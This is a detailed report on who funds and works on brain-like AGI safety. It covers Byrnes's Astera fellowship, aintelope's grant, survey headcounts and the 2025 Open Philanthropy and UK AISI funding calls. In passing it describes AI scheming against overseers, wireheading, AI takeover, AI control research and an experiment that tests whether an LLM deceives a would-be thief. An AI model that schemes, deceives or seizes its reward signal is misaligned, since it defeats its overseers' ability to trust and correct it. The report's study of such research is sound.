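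The length of the support probably mattered even more. When Byrnes joined Astera, he had a vague idea that social instincts depend on brief simulations of other people's feelings, but he couldn't name one that worked that way. In late 2023 he found a candidate, a drive to feel liked or admired. He then realised he didn't understand social status well enough to use the idea, and spent part of 2024 studying status. Many of the leads he followed for the rest of the year were dead ends. He published his sketch of the compassion / spite circuit at the end of 2024, more than two years after he was hired. On one-year grants, he would have had to reapply twice before then, the first time without an answer to the question he was being paid to work on.

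The research position Astera funded did much less to enlarge the field. Byrnes thanks a colleague and several people who read his drafts, but mentions no students or assistants. He prefers research to outreach and field-building, which he finds stressful and doesn't think are what he does best, although he makes an exception for outreach to neuroscientists.

It also left the subject dependent on one rich man's interest. If McCaleb had changed his mind in 2023, most of the paid work on brain-like AGI safety would have stopped until Byrnes found another sponsor. But Byrnes was still listed as a research fellow at Astera in late August 2026. The job hasn't obviously made him more cautious about what he says. Astera now also pays for an attempt to build brain-inspired AGI, and he still publishes posts about how frightening that kind of AGI would be, though there is no way to tell from the public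 record whether he has ever held something back.

### Zarncke's $16,600

Zarncke's team is the clearest example of Byrnes's series drawing in new people. *Brain-like AGI project aintelope*, the post that introduced the team in August 2022, describes three members of Hamburg's effective altruism community: a data scientist, a Python developer who had programmed games, and Zarncke, who had run the technical side of a startup. They started in June, a few weeks after Byrnes finished the series. By August they had a toy world, a simple reinforcement learner to act in it, and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources.

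They wanted to know whether a fairly simple set of instincts could produce complex behaviour, and whether agents with instincts would learn faster than agents without them. They then planned to put several agents together and see whether a few instincts were enough to make them behave prosocially, ideally as though they valued altruism or honesty. These are good questions for a small team, which can use a toy world to find out that a proposed instinct fails long before anyone knows how the human version works.

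A public grant aggregator lists a $16,600 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to Zarncke in October 2022. In the interview *Humans of AI Safety with Gunnar Zarncke*, he confirms the source but not the amount, and says the money helped him found aintelope as an organisation. At first he had spent about ten hours a week on the project after work.

Zarncke's grant was small even for a fund that specialises in small grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023), the fund's report on the 16 months from January 2022, covers 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each. Zarncke received less than half that. At the price his team expected to pay for graphics chips, the money would have covered about a year of computing and left very little for wages.

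In spring 2021 the same fund had given Adam Shimi, a computer scientist, $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research, 3.6 times the size of Zarncke's grant. At Shimi's rate of $5,000 a month, Zarncke's $16,600 would have paid one researcher for a little over three months, so it was too little for three people with other jobs to become full-time researchers. Because the two grants had different purposes, the gap doesn't show that the fund thought less of brain-like AGI.

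The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report gives the full reasons for Shimi's grant, which suggest the obstacles a newcomer to brain-like AGI safety would have faced. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote the explanation, set "a fairly high bar" for long-term independent research because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. He was also a little worried that Shimi's papers in his old field had only six citations. But Shimi had a doctorate and an hour a week of informal mentoring from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, and he wanted to join an organisation once the pandemic made that easier.

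Someone who wanted to study social instincts could have had a doctorate, but there was hardly anyone except Byrnes to mentor them and no organisation for them to join afterwards. A fund that quite reasonably looked for all three would end up supporting people in parts of the field where others already worked.

In the same round, the fund paid Marc-Everin Carauleanu $2,491 to write about what cognition and evolution might teach alignment researchers, so it was not hostile to the subject. But money soon became harder to get. Bergal reports that applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022, just after Zarncke's grant, the fund raised its standards because donors were giving less to long-term causes. Bergal estimates that the new standards would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

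Aintelope doesn't seem to have published answers to its original questions. It turned to building a benchmarking toolkit, which Zarncke describes as a more user-centred product that other researchers could use to test their own agents. The toolkit gives agents a safety score based on whether they can share resources and cope with needs like hunger, where the aim is to have enough rather than as much as possible. These tests are useful because ordinary reinforcement learners tend to maximise everything, but researchers couldn't tell from a good score which instincts make an agent kind.

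Zarncke mentions no second grant in the interview, but he says that AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, approached aintelope and the two began working together. Most of his team were still volunteers. The Foresight Institute's profile page, *Gunnar Zarncke*, lists him as managing director of aintelope, now a German non-profit.

### The other names

By the end of 2022 Byrnes had listed eight other people who were applying neuroscience to AI safety, besides Zarncke's team. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a supplement to a 2023 survey of alignment research, repeats six of the names: Eli Sennesh, Adam Safron, Seth Herd, Nathan Helm-Burger, Jon Garcia and Patrick Butlin. The compilers were not sure that anyone using biology for alignment was still active apart from Byrnes and one other researcher. There is little public information about who, if anyone, paid most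 of these people for this work. Linda Linsefors, who was on Byrnes's list and still reads his drafts, was by 2023 helping to run a programme where new researchers of all kinds could try out alignment work.

Herd's case is the best documented of these and the most informative. He joined a laboratory at the start of his doctorate in 1999 and stayed until mid-2022, building neural network models of attention, memory and decision-making. This was excellent preparation for work on brain-like AGI safety, and he had worried about AGI since about 2004. Astera then made him a research fellow, according to his profile. The fellowship gave him a salary and a colleague who shared his interests.

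He now works mainly on LLMs. In *My research agenda and work* (2026), he estimates a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the first AI capable of taking over will be an advanced LLM with added human-like abilities, such as lasting memory, better planning and a sense of when it might be wrong. He calls such a system "loosely brainlike" and uses his knowledge of neuroscience to predict how the additions might change its goals. For example, an LLM that keeps learning after its release may not keep the goals its developers gave it.

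Herd still finds Byrnes's scenario, in which a more thoroughly brain-like system could overtake LLMs, quite plausible. He also caught a mistake in a draft of Byrnes's posts on social drives, which led to a complete rewrite. But he thinks his time is better spent elsewhere. Lack of training can't explain this, and neither can lack of money, since the same foundation pays for both men's work.

### Why so few people joined

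More money would surely have helped. Zarncke's team might have finished its experiments if its members had been able to leave their jobs, and a neuroscientist with a secure post is unlikely to give it up for a year's grant. But there is no sign that funders turned away many good applicants, though such applicants might exist, since funds seldom publish their rejections. Still, the work costs little beyond salaries, and the two people who had steady salaries made different choices about what to study.

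Having nowhere to learn the subject looks like a more serious obstacle. When Zarncke's team presented its project at a summer school in Prague in August 2022, three participants offered to collaborate with the team, which then had three members. A later weekend together in person was so energizing that Zarncke compared it to having their own conference. He had also begun contacting other researchers interested in brain-like AI, and says that something like a research community started to grow. One talk and one weekend are limited evidence, but they suggest that interested people existed and mostly hadn't met.

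Byrnes could work without a laboratory because he had LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. In a comment on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, he wrote that he could never have entered the field without them, and that the discussions under his posts were far more productive than those elsewhere online. In 2023 he gave $3,250 to the organisation that runs both sites. An online forum suits someone who will teach himself neuroscience and then argue about it in writing for years, but most people probably need a supervisor.

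It is less clear that needing to know both neuroscience and AI keeps people out. Byrnes started as a physicist. Zarncke thinks cognitive scientists, teachers and Python programmers could all contribute. That seems right for simulations, but less so for working out what a cell group in the hypothalamus does. People with both skills also tend to have jobs that reward other work. Herd had a theory of how the brain moves from one thought to the next, but it was too vague to publish and didn't fit his laboratory's funding. The laboratory could publish network models instead, and doing so let its members spend time on theory.

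Some of these researchers also kept their work to themselves. Herd decided not to publish that theory for fear of speeding up AGI, though he now doubts it would have. Zarncke's team kept its code private for a similar reason. Their caution is understandable, since a good account of how the brain learns could help others build the system these researchers worry about. But secrecy also keeps newcomers from building on the work, and this does more harm in a field of a few people than in one of a thousand.

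Byrnes published the series as blog posts. He considered journals several times and always decided against them, although at the end of 2024 he was planning to turn some of his ideas into a paper for a neuroscience journal. Several people told him they wanted to cite the series but couldn't, or wouldn't, cite a forum post. In 2025 he and Ash Dorsey, who did most of the conversion, turned it into a 200-page preprint. The preprint removes an obstacle for academics, who need to cite what they build on, and it may bring some into the field over the next few years. The lack of one can't have mattered much to the people on the 2022 and 2023 lists, who had already read the posts.

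The rise of LLMs probably did more than any of this. Byrnes finished the series in May 2022, and ChatGPT came out six months later. Anyone deciding what to work on in 2023 could study systems that millions of people were already using, or a machine that might not exist for decades. Herd had the money, the training and the colleague, and he still moved to LLM work. His is only one career, but it is the only case in which most of the other explanations don't apply. If he is typical and a funder offered ten more fellowships for brain-like AGI safety, some of the fellows might be working on LLMs a few years later.

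No new grant for research on the safety of brain-like AGI seems to have become public in 2026. Byrnes began the year planning either to make progress on the alignment problem for brain-like AGI or to show that it has no solution. He also wrote about LLMs. His August post on four ways they can go wrong had 382 points on LessWrong by the end of the month, compared with 148 for his July post on the dangers of reinforcement learning, the subject he is paid to study.

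## How published reviews judged and counted the programme, 2022 to 2025

A funder who knows little neuroscience might want a second opinion on Byrnes's work before paying for more of it, but only a handful of people have published one since 2022, mostly in a few paragraphs. A yearly survey has also estimated how many researchers work on the subject.

### An early opinion

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland reviewed the programme in August 2022, three months after Byrnes finished the series, in an overview called *What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They counted about four researchers on brain-like AGI safety and thought it would be good for one more person to work on it, which is a weaker claim than saying that the field should move towards it.

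They also thought this research less likely than other safety work to help somebody build more powerful AI. Funders have reason to care about that, because a technique that makes an LLM better at following instructions also makes it a better product. No product depends on knowing how the hypothalamus produces compassion. But the point holds better for research on social instincts than for brain-like AGI safety as a whole, because other parts of the subject could help build more powerful AI. Herd kept his theory to himself for that reason.

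Their overview put the chance that AGI will be brain-like at about 30 per cent, while Byrnes put it at "well over" 50. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because Byrnes defines brain-like broadly and someone using a narrower definition would give a lower number. The reviewer also acknowledged not having read the whole series, so the 30 per cent is mostly a general view of where AI was heading, formed three months before ChatGPT came out. It is the only outside estimate in any of these reviews.

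The 2022 count of four is also hard to compare with later figures, because it counts people, while the later surveys use full-time equivalents (FTEs). If one of the four worked full time and the other three worked ten hours a week after their day jobs, as Zarncke did at first, the total would be 1 + 3 × 10/40 = 1.75 FTE, assuming a 40-hour week. The fall from four in 2022 to one in 2023 may therefore represent only a small drop in working time.

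### The yearly surveys

The surveys began in 2023, and their compilers call them "shallow reviews". They are long lists of research agendas in technical AI safety, with a summary of each, some researchers' names, recent publications, funders, known critiques and a guess at the number of FTEs. The compilers listed Byrnes's work as "Social-instinct AGI" with 1 FTE in both 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they renamed the entry "Brainlike-AGI Safety" and gave a range of 1 to 5 FTEs. Byrnes is the only researcher they name for this entry in any of the three years, and Astera is the only funder.

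*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) was compiled in about an hour per entry, using only public information, by people who said they were specialists in almost none of it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) allowed about two hours per entry. The preprint of Byrnes's series alone would take nearly seven hours to read at two minutes a page. That schedule was too short to assess the programme, and the reviews don't claim to have done so. The 2024 edition warns that activity is not the same as progress and says it doesn't comment on quality. The closest the reviews came to a verdict on Byrnes was to call his agenda "sustained and novel".

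The 2024 edition came out on 29 December without him, even though its compilers had started from the previous year's list, which included him, and had scraped every post on the Alignment Forum, where he publishes often. They had then looked closely at the top 100 posts, chosen by readers' votes and by novelty. On 31 December he left a good-natured comment saying that they couldn't cover everything and linking to his own account of the year, and the compilers restored his entry.

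For about two days, a funder using the list to see who worked on what would have found nothing on brain-like AGI safety. Byrnes reads these forums and speaks up, but a neuroscientist who had never heard of the survey might never have been added. Another reader of the same edition pointed out that it also lacked the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit that promotes AGI modelled on the brain.

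The survey aimed partly to show funders what others had already paid for, which the compilers admitted was hard. In 2024 they recorded $6,398,000 in publicly announced funding over two years for Redwood Research's work on AI control, $700,050 for Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training, and $123,000 for a three-person mathematical programme. Byrnes's entry has no figure. A foundation that employs a researcher doesn't have to announce a grant, so his salary isn't counted in grant totals. In 2025 the compilers stopped collecting funding figures.

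The compilers also guessed which problems from a standard list each agenda would help with if it succeeded. For Byrnes they chose only one, that human values are fragile and hard to specify. They classed his work as aimed at the worst case, in which AIs readily seek power and deceive people. In 2024 they linked several other agendas, but not his, to another problem on the list, that humanlike minds are not necessarily safe. This is the obvious objection to an AGI with social instincts, and Byrnes takes it seriously himself.

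### "Not found"

The restored 2024 entry has "Not found" under "Critiques", where the 2023 edition had a question mark. This does not show that the argument had survived scrutiny, or that nobody cared enough to attack it.

It was normal for an agenda to have no critiques listed that year. The compilers found none for at least 20 other agendas, including those of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which had between 10 and 50 people, and Palisade Research, which had more than $2.8 million in public funding.

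The programme's small size doesn't fully explain why it drew so little criticism. Shard theory, which describes an agent's values as separate influences on its decisions, had between 1 and 10 FTEs. Like Byrnes, its proponents use humans as a model for thinking about AGI. Yet the compilers listed eight critics of shard theory, including Herd.

The search method was probably part of the problem. *Methodology*, the compilers' account of how they made the 2025 edition, explains that they looked for critiques through links from other LessWrong posts, Google Scholar citations, web-link data and manual searches. Google Scholar would have been little use for finding critiques of Byrnes before the preprint came out. The compilers considered technical critiques somewhat rare and their own coverage of them "likely severely lacking". They also cautioned against treating a missing paper or name as strong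 evidence against anybody.

People who disagree with Byrnes often say so in the comments under his posts, where he often replies. One reader worried that evolution never optimised the brain to be easy to interpret, so an AGI modelled on the cortex could be even more opaque than today's neural networks. The same reader suspected that almost no one has consistent morals, and expected that copying evolved morals would copy the bad ones as well as the good. Byrnes's plan to leave out instincts such as the lust for power would partly address this, but nobody knows yet whether researchers can separate instincts that cleanly.

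Another exchange concerned Byrnes's idea of giving an AGI a desire for human flourishing. The objector expected that people would need to do more and more work to check how much flourishing the AGI's plans contained. Byrnes replied that he had only proposed having people label YouTube videos. He would love it if people could reliably check the plans, but feared that interpretability techniques wouldn't be good enough. His reply clears up a misunderstanding but doesn't remove the difficulty, because an AGI could still extend what it learned from the videos in a way nobody wanted.

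He has also answered critics in full posts, such as *AGI safety warrants planning ahead*, his July 2024 response to Dileep George, an AI researcher who takes inspiration from the brain. Anyone looking for objections to the programme could have started with that post.

Byrnes asked in 2022 for a check on his neuroscience, and none of these arguments provides one. If he is right that most evolutionary psychologists would object to it, and none has published an objection, the most likely explanation is that they haven't read him. A funder should probably take "Not found" to mean that the people best placed to find a mistake haven't yet examined his work.

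### Kosoy's assessment

Vanessa Kosoy wrote the most substantial outside assessment, in a comment under the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*. She leads the learning-theoretic agenda, the three-person mathematical programme mentioned above, which is meant to produce a theory of intelligent agents, both human and AI, for proving that an AI is aligned with a person. She called Byrnes's programme interesting and potentially very useful, though not quite for the reason he gives.

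Kosoy describes his goal as reverse-engineering the human utility function, or at least some of its central features. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number based on how much an agent wants it. She doesn't expect researchers to find an explicit version of the human one that programmers could write into an AI.

Kosoy's comment is too short to show whether she thinks the innate drives themselves are too messy to write down, or only that a person's values as a whole are. If she means only the values, her doubt may be less of a problem for Byrnes's plan than it seems, because he is looking only for the rules behind the drives, ideally as readable pseudocode, and someone could find those without being able to write down everything a person values. But he wants programmers to put a version of those rules into an AGI's reward function, so if she means the drives too, she disagrees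 with him about the main point.

Kosoy gives two reasons for valuing the work anyway. The first is that alignment is a relation between an AI and a human, so a mathematical definition of it needs a theory of agents broad enough to include humans. A theorist who never looks at brains could easily produce an elegant theory that leaves people out, and connecting brain science to the theory of agents would guard against this. The second is that she needs such a connection for her own proposal for value learning, in which an AI works out what people want instead of having programmers tell it.

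The other reason is that an AI may need some knowledge of humans before it starts. Ideally, a proof of safety would assume almost nothing about humans, but Kosoy thinks it might be difficult or impossible to build a competitive AI that way, and that designers might have to supply a few facts, such as roughly how much computing a human brain can do.

A chess example shows why this could matter. A player misses a checkmate twelve moves deep and loses. An observer who assumed she could calculate everything would conclude that she wanted to lose, while one who knew roughly how far ahead people can look would conclude that she wanted to win but didn't see the checkmate. An AI learning values from behaviour would constantly face the same ambiguity. If it needs a number for the brain's computing resources, someone has to get that number from neuroscience, and Kosoy wants what she calls a reliable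 dictionary between brain science and agent theory to make that possible.

Kosoy hopes that Byrnes's programme will connect more directly with the mathematics, and recognises that this is hard. Earlier, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes praised her knowledge but had trouble following parts of her view. He attributed this partly to differences in their underlying assumptions, and said his own confidence was low. One of his examples was wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its job.

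Kosoy's comment is the only review that gives funders a reason to support Byrnes even if his plan doesn't work. But Kosoy would like to use Byrnes's results, and the researcher who praised Byrnes in Asterisk had a similar connection, having worked on related ideas. Such people are often the best readers a small subject has, but they are unlikely to look for reasons to reject the work entirely.

### How small a share

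The table compares the programme's yearly counts with those of three agendas that appear in all three surveys: AI control, developmental interpretability (Timaeus's subject) and activation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal signals. The bottom row covers only technical research and comes from the separate headcount of AI safety organisations that gave the 2025 total of 1,100 people. The last column divides each 2025 figure by the 600 in the bottom row.

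| FTEs | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share of the technical field, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | About 4 people | 1 | 1 | 1–5 | 0.2–0.8% |
| AI control | – | About 10 | 9 | 5–50 | 0.8–8.3% |
| Developmental interpretability | – | 10 | 10 or more | 10–50 | 1.7–8.3% |
| Activation engineering | – | About 20 | 10 or more | 20–100 | 3.3–17% |
| All technical AI safety | 300 | – | – | 600 | 100% |

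Even the highest estimate puts less than 1 per cent of the researchers in brain-like AGI safety. If policy and governance staff are also counted, the range is 0.09 to 0.45 per cent. The share of publications is similar, as the 2025 edition lists six for brain-like AGI safety out of roughly 800 links, or 0.75 per cent. Byrnes's funding estimate of well under 1 per cent is for a wider group.

The trend is harder to measure. Four people out of 300 in 2022 would be 1.3 per cent, but that mixes a headcount with full-time equivalents. It is safer to assume that one person worked on the subject full time throughout. On that assumption, the share fell by half, from 0.33 to 0.17 per cent, because the technical field doubled in those three years.

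The change from 1 to "1 to 5" is not evidence that the subject grew, because the new range includes 1 and the compilers still named only Byrnes. The field-wide headcount from the same year lists him as a one-person organisation, founded in 2021 and the only one in its category. The ranges are also loose. For example, the entry for AI control covered Redwood Research in 2023 and 2024, and by 2025 it also named Britain's AI Security Institute and three large companies, yet the lower end of the estimate fell from 9 to 5.

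Categories matter even more for a subject this small, because moving one person can double the count. The 2025 edition lists Zarncke under AE Studio's "neglected approaches", an entry with 15 FTEs. Herd isn't in the brain-like entry either, which seems fair because he has moved to LLM work. A separate entry with 4 FTEs covers research on what deep learning has in common with human brains and human learning. One reader of the 2025 edition thought his own work belonged with Byrnes's. He argues that most biological needs have a healthy range, so that too much is as bad as too little, and that AI training should reflect this. Including all these people could easily bring the count to ten, but counting only people who work full-time on the safety of brain-like AGI would probably give a total of one.

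The total of 600 is also uncertain. Its compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many people each had. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. An academic objected that it leaves out many researchers who work on safety at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations, and the compiler agreed. If the true total were twice as high, every percentage in the table would halve. The shallow reviews also suggest a higher total. Their compilers estimated that a single agenda, the routine work of training LLMs to behave well, had more than 1,000 FTEs in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. Whether those people count as safety researchers affects the total much more than anything in the brain-like entry could.

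Readers also found plain mistakes in the 2025 edition. Someone from AE Studio reported that the three publications listed for the company had correct links but titles that didn't match any real work. The one critique listed didn't seem to exist either, and its web address included "example-critique". The reader suspected that a language model had made them up. According to *Methodology*, the compilers gave language models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, asked ten friends to read the draft, and then asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best. Even so, at least one agenda with no known critics in 2024 was listed with an apparently made-up critique in 2025. The brain-like entry shows no sign of a similar mistake, and the compilers thank Byrnes, among others, for comments.

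Arb Research did that survey with money from Coefficient Giving, which could itself use an accurate list. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the last two came out in the second half of December. The compilers say they are thinking of updating the list continuously instead of once a year. They estimate that the field grows by about 20 per cent a year, and expect that a list this detailed will eventually be too much to compile by hand, even with help from language models.

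## What the large funders' calls for proposals asked for

Coefficient Giving paid for the 2025 survey. Earlier that year, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. That summer the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project, a fund that grew to £27 million. Both funders published criteria detailed enough to check whether reverse-engineering human social instincts, one of Byrnes's five-star problems, could have won a grant.

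### The two calls

Most of the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) are ways of studying LLMs. Researchers could look for inputs that make a model pursue forbidden goals, test whether it fakes good behaviour during training, monitor its internal activity or try to erase dangerous knowledge from it. The summaries of the 21 areas don't mention neuroscience. Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund eight of the areas and set a high bar for three. Grants would usually range from $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants could start by writing just 300 words.

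The planned $40 million was more than 25 times Byrnes's estimate of what funders spend in a year on all technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs. One per cent of the $40 million, or $400,000, would have paid a researcher for two or three years.

The pages for the call don't list the winners, but Granted AI, a site for finding grants, reproduces a September 2025 university notice about Huan Sun, a computer scientist who won two grants from the call.

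Open Philanthropy asked for little research on alignment itself, meaning how to build an AI that does what its developer intended, even for LLMs. A commenter on the forum post *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* liked many of the topics but was sad that so few were about alignment. The commenter thought the most relevant area was the search for alternatives to adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that make it fail. Open Philanthropy had also invited "moonshots", entirely new ways to align superintelligence, but the commenter didn't expect much to come of those.

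The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By the time British ministers announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about 7 per cent of all applications and nearly 60 per cent of shortlisted ones succeeded. If the funded projects share the whole £27 million, they receive £450,000 each on average.

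The announcement describes three of the winning projects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. None of these is routine work on LLMs, so UK AISI was evidently willing to fund unusual ideas, but researchers could start on all three without waiting for a new kind of AI.

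### Would research on social instincts qualify?

The hardest of Open Philanthropy's conditions to meet is the first, that a project should "either study LLMs or have insights that are plausibly transferable to LLMs". An applicant could reasonably argue that a reward function that makes an agent kind might also be useful for LLMs, since companies now train them partly by reinforcement learning. But Byrnes would have trouble making this argument, because he thinks that safety research for brain-like AGI hardly overlaps with safety research for LLM-like AGI.

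Research on the safety of brain-like AGI would fit most naturally under "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence", one of the three areas marked with a dagger. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a longer guide to the 21 areas, gives the criteria for a moonshot. Applicants had to explain how their work would prevent problems such as scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while secretly working against the people overseeing it. The table applies these criteria, and the five that UK AISI used, to a project on social instincts.

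| Funder | What the funder wanted | How the project would do |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Relevance to LLMs | Doubtful |
| | A record of progress on hard problems with little feedback | Well, if Byrnes led it |
| | Expertise in the subject | Well, with a neuroscientist on the team |
| | A way to reduce or avoid scheming and similar threats | Well, if the whole plan worked |
| | Tractable central problems and some real-world feedback | Badly |
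| | Preferably, computing costs that can compete with LLMs | Unknown |
| UK AISI | Relevance to preventing harmful actions by AI | Well |
| | Feasibility within the time and budget | Well for one brain circuit, badly for the whole plan |
| | Novelty | Well |
| | Tangible outputs that others can use | Partly |
| | A team likely to deliver | Well, from an eligible organisation |

Tractability is a problem because the easier parts of the research are only distantly related to AGI. For example, an applicant could propose to check the compassion / spite circuit against a wiring map of a mouse's hypothalamus. The project would be clear and get plenty of real-world feedback, but a reviewer would want to know how it would make a superintelligence safe. That depends on the rest of Byrnes's plan, and he says its problems may have no solution.

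Open Philanthropy offered three- or six-month planning grants for moonshots, to pay for writing a fuller proposal, getting advice and finding partners. Such a grant could have helped someone recruit a neuroscientist, but it wouldn't have paid for much of the research, since Byrnes needed more than two years at Astera to reach his first sketch of a circuit.

Byrnes's essays might have had a better chance of funding than his neuroscience. Under "Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", Open Philanthropy wanted people with a record of clear writing to describe neglected dangers or argue for and against research agendas, and gave Kosoy's account of her own agenda as an example. Byrnes's posts on why reinforcement learning frightens him are similar, but Open Philanthropy marked this area with a dagger too.

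UK AISI's rules left more room for research on brain-like AGI safety. *Our priority research areas* defines the scope by two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place. Building social instincts into an AI is one possible answer to the second. Projects that addressed either question could qualify even if they tackled none of the problems listed.

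Applicants still had to choose a heading. The closest match is probably UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, which includes stopping agents from exploiting their reward functions. Its detailed problems mostly concern the training of LLMs, so a proposal about innate drives would have addressed a problem the organisers hadn't listed. Despite its name, UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* covers the people who supervise AI. Its topics include, for example, whether raters make better judgements when they have more time, and how to keep auditors alert when nearly everything they see is fine.

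Byrnes would have had more trouble with the application process than with the scope. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the first stage allowed 500 words to describe the problem and the proposed solution, and another 500 for deliverables and a timeline. Byrnes's preprint is 200 pages long. The organisers had planned to announce the first-stage results one week after the deadline, which left reviewers little time to learn an unfamiliar subject.

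Successful applicants would normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. Byrnes would probably have struggled to set milestones for 2024, because he spent much of that year following leads that came to nothing. Applicants also had to belong to a university, non-profit or company. Zarncke's group, now a German non-profit, could have met that rule, and its simulations of instinct-driven agents would have suited milestones better than Byrnes's search through the hypothalamus.

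Researchers could therefore have submitted a project on social instincts to both funders, but it would have been at a serious disadvantage with Open Philanthropy. It would have had a fair chance of being judged relevant by UK AISI, but would then have had to compete with 800 others.

### Why funders and laboratories prefer current methods

One of Open Philanthropy's two main reasons for its choices was urgency. It thought that AI might automate most of knowledge workers' tasks within a few years, and that LLM agents, meaning LLMs that carry out tasks on their own, would do this. If so, safety researchers should test those agents while there is still time to fix them.

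The other reason concerns the longer term, where Open Philanthropy agreed with Byrnes on many points. It was "far from confident" that any existing technique would keep working on AI much smarter than people, and it expected the answer to require fundamental research. But it wanted that research to explain the behaviour of neural networks like today's. It also preferred experiments on current LLMs to mathematics or theorising wherever an experiment could answer the question, and nobody can run such an experiment on a brain-like AGI.

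Open Philanthropy also cited the limits of its own expertise, describing its list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". For moonshots, it added that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". This is a sensible reason for caution, because a funder who can't tell good neuroscience from bad will probably fund some of each. It also makes a small field likely to stay small, since funders tend to hire evaluators from fields that already have researchers. A careful check of Byrnes's neuroscience, the first item on his 2022 list, would give such a funder some basis for judging proposals.

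AI companies also have to make their own products safe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025. They thought very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrated on "anytime" measures, which engineers could add to the existing training process at short notice. These measures are most useful if AGI comes out of that process, which is the paper's first assumption.

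Shah and colleagues call this "current paradigm continuation". They define the paradigm by its growing use of computing power and data, its reliance on learning and search to turn those into abilities, and its steady supply of more efficient algorithms. The definition covers LLMs and the kind of reinforcement learning that mastered the board game Go. Their examples of what it excludes are uploaded human minds and systems that hardly learn. Brain-like AGI, as Byrnes describes it, learns from experience and plans, so it would arguably count as part of the current paradigm.

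Some of Google DeepMind's plan might carry over to brain-like AGI. A brain-like AGI would need a signal that distinguishes good actions from bad, and Shah and colleagues want AI systems to help people provide one when the actions become too complicated for people to judge alone. But they leave "goal drift" for future work, and this is one of the problems Byrnes worries about most. His main objection to planting desires in an AGI is that the meaning of those desires may change as the AGI keeps learning.

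To support the assumption, the paper first gives evidence that progress won't soon stall. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the paper cites an analysis that found a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. About every eight months, better algorithms had also halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability.

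Shah and colleagues argue that no rival is likely to replace the current approach to AI. Companies have bought the chips and hired people with the right skills for it, and investors have little reason to risk money on something new while it keeps improving. Shah and colleagues knew of no alternative that came close. They concede that the rising cost of frontier AI could make a cheaper method attractive, and that science has been through many paradigm shifts. LLMs have continued to improve quickly since the paper came out, which so far supports its argument.

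They also consider what would happen if they were wrong. If progress stalled, their plan would "fail relatively gracefully", because the dangerous systems it prepares for would probably not arrive. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

Byrnes expects LLMs to stall short of AGI and something more like the brain to then overtake them. The paper treats these as separate objections, but its own reasoning connects them. Investors have little reason to try alternatives while LLMs keep improving, but a stall would encourage them to look elsewhere. A stall, which Shah and colleagues consider fairly harmless, could therefore lead to a more brain-like approach overtaking LLMs, which would upset their plans.

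Their choice may still be reasonable for a company that builds LLMs. They write that slower research is worth funding too. Their examples are the theory of agents, the science of deep learning and formal mathematical methods, but not neuroscience.

### Neuroscience that researchers can test on an LLM

Funders have supported ideas from neuroscience when researchers could test them on existing models. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Marc Carauleanu's writing on cognition and evolution, and he later worked on "self-other overlap" at AE Studio. The idea comes from research on empathy, which suggests that people use some of the same brain activity to represent their own feelings and other people's.

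The researchers give an LLM pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else. They then train the model further to shrink the difference between the internal activity that the two prompts produce. They hope this will make the model more honest, because a deceiver has to keep track of the difference between what it knows and what it wants someone else to believe.

In the main test, a character who wants to steal one of the model's possessions asks which room to go to. One room contains a cheap item and the other an expensive one. The researchers count it as deception if the model sends the thief to the cheap item.

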